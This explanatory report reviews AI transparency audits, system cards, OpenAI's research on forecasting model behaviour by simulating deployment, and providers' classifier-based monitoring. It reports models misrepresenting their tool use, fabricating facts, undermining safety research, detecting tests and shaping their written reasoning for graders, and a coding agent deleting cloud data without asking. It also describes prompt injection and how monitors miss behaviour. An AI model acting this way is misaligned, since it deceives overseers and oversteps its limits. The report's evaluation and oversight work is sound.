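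The auditors reached the opposite result on the preceding indicator, which covers security incidents. Anthropic promised to acknowledge outside reports within three business days but did not commit to disclosing its own incidents. It told the auditors that disclosure would show attackers its weak points and force its security staff to spend time reassuring customers. The auditors still gave it the point because the policy was clear about how to report an incident and about the company's right to publish.

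Anthropic thus earned a point for a policy that doesn't commit it to disclosing anything, but none for the threat reports it had published. The scorers had some reason for this, because outsiders can use a policy to anticipate what a company will do next time, while the company can stop publishing voluntary reports whenever it likes. But the threat reports contain far more information about how people misuse Claude.

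### The 2025 results

The table gives each company's total out of 100, and the percentage of points it earned in three categories about life after release.

| Company | Total | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 29% | 43% |
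| Amazon | 39 | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 40.69 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but its stated mean of 40.69 matches only the figures in the table.

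The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk when they build on it, and so ask for more information than consumers do. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored 39, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Companies that had signed the EU Code, counting xAI's partial signature, averaged 11.2 points more than those that had not, but IBM alone accounts for more than half of that gap. The researchers think the Code came out too late to have affected the scores.

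The usage data category covers how much people use a model, for what, and where. No company gave detailed statistics on the amount of usage, although the auditors wanted only the number of queries per month, rounded to one significant figure. The company Writer still scored 100% on usage data, probably because a new rule gives a point to a company that lacks the information but names whoever holds it. Writer told the auditors that it lacks key information on how its customers use its models.

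The impact category covers products, customers, government contracts and benefits. Anthropic did better in this category than most of its large competitors because it publishes analyses of what people use Claude for, with statistics by country. It also earned a point for a customer's study of pupils in African schools who used a tutor built on Claude, but it would not name its largest customers or say how many people use its products each month.

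The monitoring score mostly measures whether outsiders have a way to tell the company about a problem. Its seven indicators cover rewards for finding faults, a procedure for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, the policies on security incidents and misuse, cooperation with governments, and user feedback. None concerns production traffic, so a provider that never samples its users' conversations could still receive a full score.

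Companies disclosed little about what outsiders tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but both scored 0 on user feedback because neither publishes a summary of users' complaints. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also records a 0 for statistics on enforcing the usage policy. Anthropic earned that point by reporting 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals, of which 1,000 succeeded. That success rate of about 3% could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers were strict.

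All 13 companies publish a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) have no stated protocol for labeling, replacing and retiring versions. A company can also pass the change log indicator by listing new features. Anthropic received its point for entries about new models, image support and summaries of the model's reasoning, which include almost nothing about how the model's answers changed.

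Some companies defended withholding information. Anthropic repeated the same sentence for 27 indicators, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computation, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. These concerns are valid for some of the questions about training, but less convincing for a summary of user complaints, which would reveal little about how a company builds its models.

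### How much transparency fell

The mean score fell by about 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of that drop was not caused by companies becoming more secretive.

First, the two editions scored different companies, which accounts for most of the drop. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the companies that left had averaged more than 60. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

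Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged; 55 are new and 36 are adapted from older ones. Many became stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The researchers came to think that broad labels such as "text generation" were useless, and in 2025 a company had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies had to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Rescoring the 2024 documents under the 2025 rules would separate the effect of the new rules from real changes in disclosure, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing so.

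The method also changed for two of the nine companies. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote them in 2025. Anthropic replied at length to its draft scores, so the switch may not have lowered its score much.

The specific facts that companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. The example most relevant to post-release governance is how OpenAI enforces its usage policy. The company described automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans for GPT-4, but for o3 it gave the auditors only one sentence, about the model refusing some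 image requests.

New scoring rules cannot explain these losses. The losses show that some companies now publish less than they used to, though OpenAI may well have kept enforcing its policy exactly as before. The direction of the change seems credible for the companies that lost the most points, but the 17-point figure is not a reliable measure of its size.

### Why another audit rates xAI highly

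xAI came joint last in the Index, yet Mamirov and colleagues place it among the best-documented companies in their *AI Transparency Atlas*, at about 80%. They scored 50 models with an automated system that searches the web for documents on each topic. Three language models then label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

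The audits disagree mainly because they count different things. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of an Atlas score, and training data makes up 15%. The Atlas has no section on usage, monitoring or incidents. xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrate on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which carry the most weight in the Atlas. A third of the Index's points are for resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing, and another 19 points are for usage, impact and monitoring, where xAI scored 0.

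The audits also covered different models. The Index scored Grok 3, while the Atlas's review of leading companies' documents covers the later Grok 4.1, and xAI may have published more by then.

The scoring methods may widen the gap further. The Index's criteria are often very specific. For example, a company gets credit for a reproducible test only if it releases the code and prompts. The Atlas uses language models to judge whether information is detailed. When the Index team tried an AI agent for a similar task, the agent sometimes offered irrelevant material that seemed to fit. The same mistake in the Atlas would raise scores, and no company had a chance to correct the record. The Atlas score is still useful to someone who wants to know whether xAI tests its models for dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't measure what xAI does once people are using them.

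The Atlas is more valuable for showing how inconsistent the documents are. Mamirov and colleagues examined documents from five leading companies and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A hospital comparing two models could easily miss a warning because one developer put it under an unexpected heading.

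More than 90% of the cards covered a model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% covered safety testing, often superficially. Among the 50 scored models, the largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

### Safety frameworks and agents

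Auditors have applied similar methods to safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use at any competitor on each item would score 54%, so most companies could improve by adopting existing practices.

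The paper's more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. This weakens the case for basing regulation on frameworks that companies write themselves. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but only if the framework is specific enough to establish a violation.

A more recent audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gives nine companies letter grades based on the views of expert reviewers. On information sharing, three companies received a B- or better and the other six a D+ or worse. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its grades use a different scale from the Transparency Index, so they do not update that index, but they suggest that a wide gap between companies persisted into 2026. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google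 DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development near certain danger points, changes that an audit would have missed if it checked only whether a framework existed.

Documentation is even scarcer for AI agents. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that only 4 had their own system card. Many agents run on a model that has a system card, but that card may not cover the tools and permissions the agent adds, which can let the model act on a bad answer instead of only giving it to a user in a chat window.

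### A close reading of one system card

Scorecards cannot easily detect a document that contains the right facts but plays them down. Someone has to read the document closely and compare it with others. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, did this for Anthropic's system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the work.

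The researchers concluded that the card makes its results sound easier to verify than they are. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest scores because they depend on Anthropic's private test software, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers cannot select through the API. The researchers found the same practice at OpenAI and Google.

Their sharpest criticism concerns safety results that got worse. According to Simula, the card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to evaluate its behaviour. The card also reports weaker protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take control of a model, and poorer handling of self-harm. The researchers accept that Anthropic disclosed all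 this, but object that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

The complaint about emphasis seems fair if the summary describes the card accurately, since few readers will work through hundreds of pages to find a bad result. But the sevenfold increase does not show how common the behaviour was, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% would both fit. Simula could also make this criticism only because Anthropic included the test. The researchers noted similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with other companies' models and about *contamination*, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate the score.

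They also faulted Anthropic for no longer publishing some details about contamination and for the hidden safeguard on frontier AI development. The second criticism applies only to the card's first version, because Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible to users.

The weakness of a close reading is that it depends on the judgement of a few readers. The Transparency Index has two scorers and a published criterion for every point, so a company can dispute a particular decision. A close reading has no comparable rule for deciding whether a headline is too reassuring. The two methods work best together, because a scorecard can show what is missing across many companies and a close reading can show how one company presents what it includes.

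### Whether disclosure scores reward the right things

The most common objection to these audits is that they reward a company for disclosing something, whether or not it is true or useful. For example, Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, but it scored 0 on the Index's relevant indicator because it had not published the programme's terms. A company that said it had no such programme would have earned the point. A company can also earn points by saying that it has no policy to protect whistleblowers, or that it does not enforce its usage policy.

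The rule makes sense for an audit of transparency, because a customer who learns that a company does not enforce its usage policy could go elsewhere. But the total does not measure responsible conduct. IBM earned one of its points by stating that it does not train on its business customers' prompts, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. A company that trained on users' conversations would also have earned the point if it had listed its main sources.

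Companies can also learn to tailor their answers to the audit. In 2025 the team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every answer from IBM copied the sample's format. This made the answers easier to compare, but some of IBM's 31-point gain may reflect better form-filling. IBM did, however, disclose facts that no other company would, such as where it licenses its training data.

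Wan and colleagues accept part of the objection. They tightened several indicators because, they write, earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful. To deal with unreliable test results, they now give a company credit for a repeatable test only if it releases its code and prompts. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for tests of what their models can do, and only IBM did it for tests of risk. No company did it for tests of whether its safeguards work, and none disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its test questions.

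This addresses the complaint about usefulness better than the one about truth. Requiring code helps outsiders catch an exaggerated test score if they have access to the same model and enough computing power. It does not help them check statements about a company's internal conduct, such as how many accounts it banned or how quickly it responds to reports. The auditors compare those statements with a criterion but cannot verify them. They also cannot tell whether an accurate test result predicts how a model behaves in use.

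The researchers also defend scoring by arguing that it changes what companies do. Many US developers had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that made the promise had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and some did so for the first time because the auditors asked. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security or commercial risk as a reason for not answering other questions.

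Scoring has had much less effect on what companies disclose about training data, where they earned only 15% of the points for basic facts such as size and languages. The team matched its data indicators to the summary the EU now requires developers to publish. A new edition could therefore test whether a legal duty, backed by fines since August 2026, leads companies to disclose more than three rounds of public scoring did.

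## Tests of whether pre-release results predict behaviour in use

An accurate test result in a system card can still be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures for harassment. About 18% of the model's answers to a set of difficult prompts broke OpenAI's policy, but for ordinary ChatGPT conversations OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.056% of turns, roughly 300 times lower. The difficult set consists of cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs the forecast and some evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

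Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method they call *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They replayed old ChatGPT conversations through newer models, used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates they found after release.

### Why ordinary tests can mislead

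Tests can be too narrow because developers mostly test for faults they already know about. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a web search. OpenAI now calls this *calculator hacking*, but was not tracking the behaviour when it released the model.

Test prompts can also be unrepresentative. Developers write them by hand, generate them, or choose ones that caused failures before, and a model can get worse on such prompts while improving in ordinary use. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about violent crime, unsafe answers rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, but in ChatGPT they fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

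Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

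A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 26.8% of samples from a group of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But a single test of whether the model would sabotage safety work supplied about 6,000 of the group's 10,000 samples and nearly all of the remarks. Eight of the other 14 tests produced none. Recognition is therefore a much bigger problem for some documented results than for others, and a system card would be more useful if it gave the recognition rate beside each result.

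### How deployment simulation works

The forecast for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, shows the procedure:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to that message and discarded the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that were not yet on the team's list.
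4. For each kind on the list, the researchers fixed a grader, which is a set of instructions telling another model (GPT-5 Thinking) what to look for. The share of replies that the grader flagged became the forecast.
5. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the two rates.

Keeping the graders unchanged matters because a stricter or looser grader after release could make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was. Starting from real conversations removes most signs that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

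The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Each forecast needs a preceding model, so there were three forecasts. For GPT-5.4 the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm, and nine mostly concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results.

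### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a company will want to know which problems are likely to get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation-based forecasts with forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult prompts in nine categories of harmful content. Across the three forecasts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

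Thirteen cases are few, and one category, extremism, accounts for much of the gap. No model had failed the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction, and the team counted all three cases as misses. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7. Counting the misses was reasonable, because a test that every model passes is no use for forecasting. But the gap may be due more to one set of prompts that no longer separates the models than to a weakness of difficult prompts in general. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation was right 20 times and difficult prompts 16 times.

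The 13 cases are also ones in which a large change happened, which a company can't know before release, when it has only the predictions. On the paper's rounded figures, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The predicted direction was right in 10 of those 12, and the real change was at least 1.5 times in 7.

### Comparison with the preceding model

A forecast can also be made with much less computation, by assuming that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the preceding model's deployment. Simulation did not beat this baseline overall. It was more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, and the statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three.

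The table shows some of the forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

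The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and graders find it in *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. Common behaviours have a large effect on this score. Simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, but lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts and also lost on calculator hacking. These three categories account for most of the final difference, so the overall result depends on a few large successes and failures.

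The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a baseline that assumes no change. Simulation was closer than this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. This counts in the method's favour because a company most needs to foresee large changes, although the result has the same problem of hindsight.

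The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 of 13) but doesn't mention that simulation had no overall advantage over the preceding model's rates. A forum summary, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to GPT-5.4, though only 4 of the 13 cases come from that model.

### The largest miss

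The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate graders observed after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 replies, these rates correspond to about 12 and 246 cases. Using the preceding model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. The forecast also suggested that the rate would fall from that level, but it roughly tripled.

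To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the tools. These surroundings caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real surroundings, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, and they have since corrected this.

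Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the figure suggests, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Any method that predicted much higher rates of fabricated facts than of extremism would score quite highly.

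Even a perfect forecast can go out of date. In the earlier releases, a category's rate typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. A single rate in a system card is therefore best read as an estimate for the weeks after release.

### Rare behaviour and sample size

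A simulation can detect only behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that a sample of *n* replies contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the example of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 replies would contain 3 cases on average. The chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%.

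Seeing one case of a behaviour is much easier than measuring its rate. If samples contain an average of 3 cases, about a fifth of them will contain one or none, giving an estimate of a third of the true rate or less. The audit must also detect strange replies that are in the sample. Williams and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than 10 times in only about one in 200 such samples.

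The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. This is reassuring only if the audit detects everything that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is thin. The researchers showed that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common behaviour, and they checked it in retrospect.

Simulations cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for these rarer risks.

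In the invented case of the blood thinner, the bad advice appeared in 0.02% of conversations, so a simulation of 100,000 would probably have included about 20 examples. To detect them, the provider would also have needed a grader for medical errors, because none of the 20 categories covers an honest medical mistake. The grader for fabricated facts flags statements that the model's reasoning indicates are false, and the audit was limited to new forms of misalignment.

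### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about 1 million conversations recorded from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the results with rates in real use.

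The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. When Williams and colleagues tested three of the models, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were much older than the model.

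Predictions were much worse for agent-related behaviour. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They describe the 37-fold figure as raw, so a few rates close to zero may have inflated it. A second statistical measure also showed significantly worse predictions for these categories, so the finding that predictions were worse is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

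About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. They contain very little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to agents. An outside auditor could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but should not rely on it for a coding agent.

Outsiders also lack access to the models' full written reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer often gives no sign of the doubts behind it.

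Sheahan and Carroll also applied the method to 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment. They admit that an OpenAI model judging other OpenAI models may be "marking its own homework". A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does little to rule out that bias. They had no production data from the other companies, so they could not check forecasts for those companies' models.

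### What the study leaves out

The main study covered ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. A deployer such as the pharmacy chain, which uses the API with its own system prompt, therefore learns little about its own product from these forecasts. People who opt out of data sharing may ask about more sensitive subjects. Each simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user and a new model might lead each other astray over a long conversation. However, early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates.

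A more basic problem is that the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can cancel out. If a grader missed half of all harassment both before and after release, a forecast could look excellent even though both figures were half the true rate. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its graders' later counts, which match the harm to users only if the graders are accurate. OpenAI had already validated these graders for its system cards, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the judge for fabricated facts as having lower precision, meaning more of its flags are wrong. Fabricated facts was the most common category in GPT-5.4's results.

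The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later it corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. The p-values changed each time:

| Version of the analysis | Against the preceding model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
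|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that existed when GPT-5.4 came out did not significantly beat either alternative. After corrections, the advantage over difficult prompts had a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paper does not treat this as confirmation because the team made the corrections after seeing the results.

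OpenAI was studying its own method, on data that outsiders cannot inspect. However, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published the unfavourable result. It also corrected a copying error that had made simulation look better, in which GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was given as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team encourages other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. A similar study of another company's models would show whether the findings extend beyond OpenAI.

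### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published such forecasts in several system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026, it called the method experimental and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It gave more detail in the GPT-5.6 card in July. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, it forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and bad responses on mental health to fall by about 40%.

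The harassment figure is not comparable with GPT-5.5's, which was equivalent to 56 per 100,000. When OpenAI simulated both models in the same way, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes in the method. OpenAI also tested each category at a 10% significance level without allowing for the number of tests. With about 20 categories, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

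OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release. It said it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and promised to make such checks a priority. It did report a test in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, where the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures suggest the simulated surroundings were fairly realistic, but they cannot show whether a forecast for a new model came true.

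OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents used by its own staff. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict, so a second model imitates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, this model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

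For GPT-5.6 Sol, the coding simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports increases of similar magnitude when staff used the model. Of the forecasts in these later cards, this one came closest to succeeding, but it was checked only against employees' use, and OpenAI describes the match without giving both rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by the next major release, GPT-6 Astra, in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For disallowed content, OpenAI went back to reporting tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also lists difficult prompts under safe completions but includes no forecast of disallowed content like the one for GPT-5.6.

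The Astra results also cast doubt on one of the method's main advantages, that its simulated tasks are hard to recognise as tests. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test recognition in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so Astra may simply show such signs more often than they do. Imperfect tools may also be a cause, since models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, according to a reply under the forum summary. OpenAI gives these signs less weight than how often a judge mistakes a simulated run for a real one, which was 42.6%.

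OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown such signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicions. The same card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, calls this combination worrying, because a model could write what it thinks a grader wants to see while doing something else. Apollo Research tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage, and found signs of test recognition in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

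## What companies can learn from their own users' conversations

OpenAI could compare its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's later behaviour only because it holds the conversations from after the release. Outsiders rarely see users' conversations, so most evidence about harm in everyday use comes from providers' own monitoring. Providers run automatic classifiers, investigate suspicious accounts, sample conversations to estimate prevalence, and group conversations by topic to find problems they had not thought to look for.

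### Classifiers, account reviews and samples

A classifier scores a message or conversation for one kind of content, such as help with making a weapon, and flags anything above a set threshold. Some classifiers are small programs that learn from labelled examples, and others are language models given written instructions. To find known images of child sexual abuse, companies use a simpler technique, hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of those images' fingerprints. A flag can block an answer immediately or send the account to staff for review.

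In an account review, investigators examine a user's activity over time. One request for help scanning a network could come from a student or a criminal, but fifty requests aimed at the same company are easier to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was responsible. They ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds user reports as another source of leads for the features that the EU law covers.

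Classifiers and account reviews find individual cases but do not show how common a behaviour is, because nobody checks the conversations they pass over. To estimate prevalence, a provider draws a random sample and grades every conversation in it, much as OpenAI did when it checked its deployment simulations. As with those simulations, the sample may contain too few cases of a rare fault to measure its rate.

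### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (one in every 100,000) are harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 990 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If *p* is the prevalence of harm, *s* the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then precision is *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. In this example it is just under 1%. Although the classifier seems extremely accurate, a provider that banned users based on it alone would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

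Providers can filter out false alarms by sending each alarm to a slower, more careful second stage, such as a larger model. Suppose this stage confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 990 | About 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
| With second stage | 891 | About 1,000 | 47% | 109 |

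If each alarm takes two minutes to check, human reviewers would need about 3,400 hours for all the classifier's alarms. The second stage would reduce this to 63 hours, but the provider would miss about 100 more harmful conversations.

The second-stage error rate may be higher than 1%. Harmless conversations reach the second stage because they resemble harmful ones, and a second model may misclassify them for the same reason. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, precision would be only about 8%.

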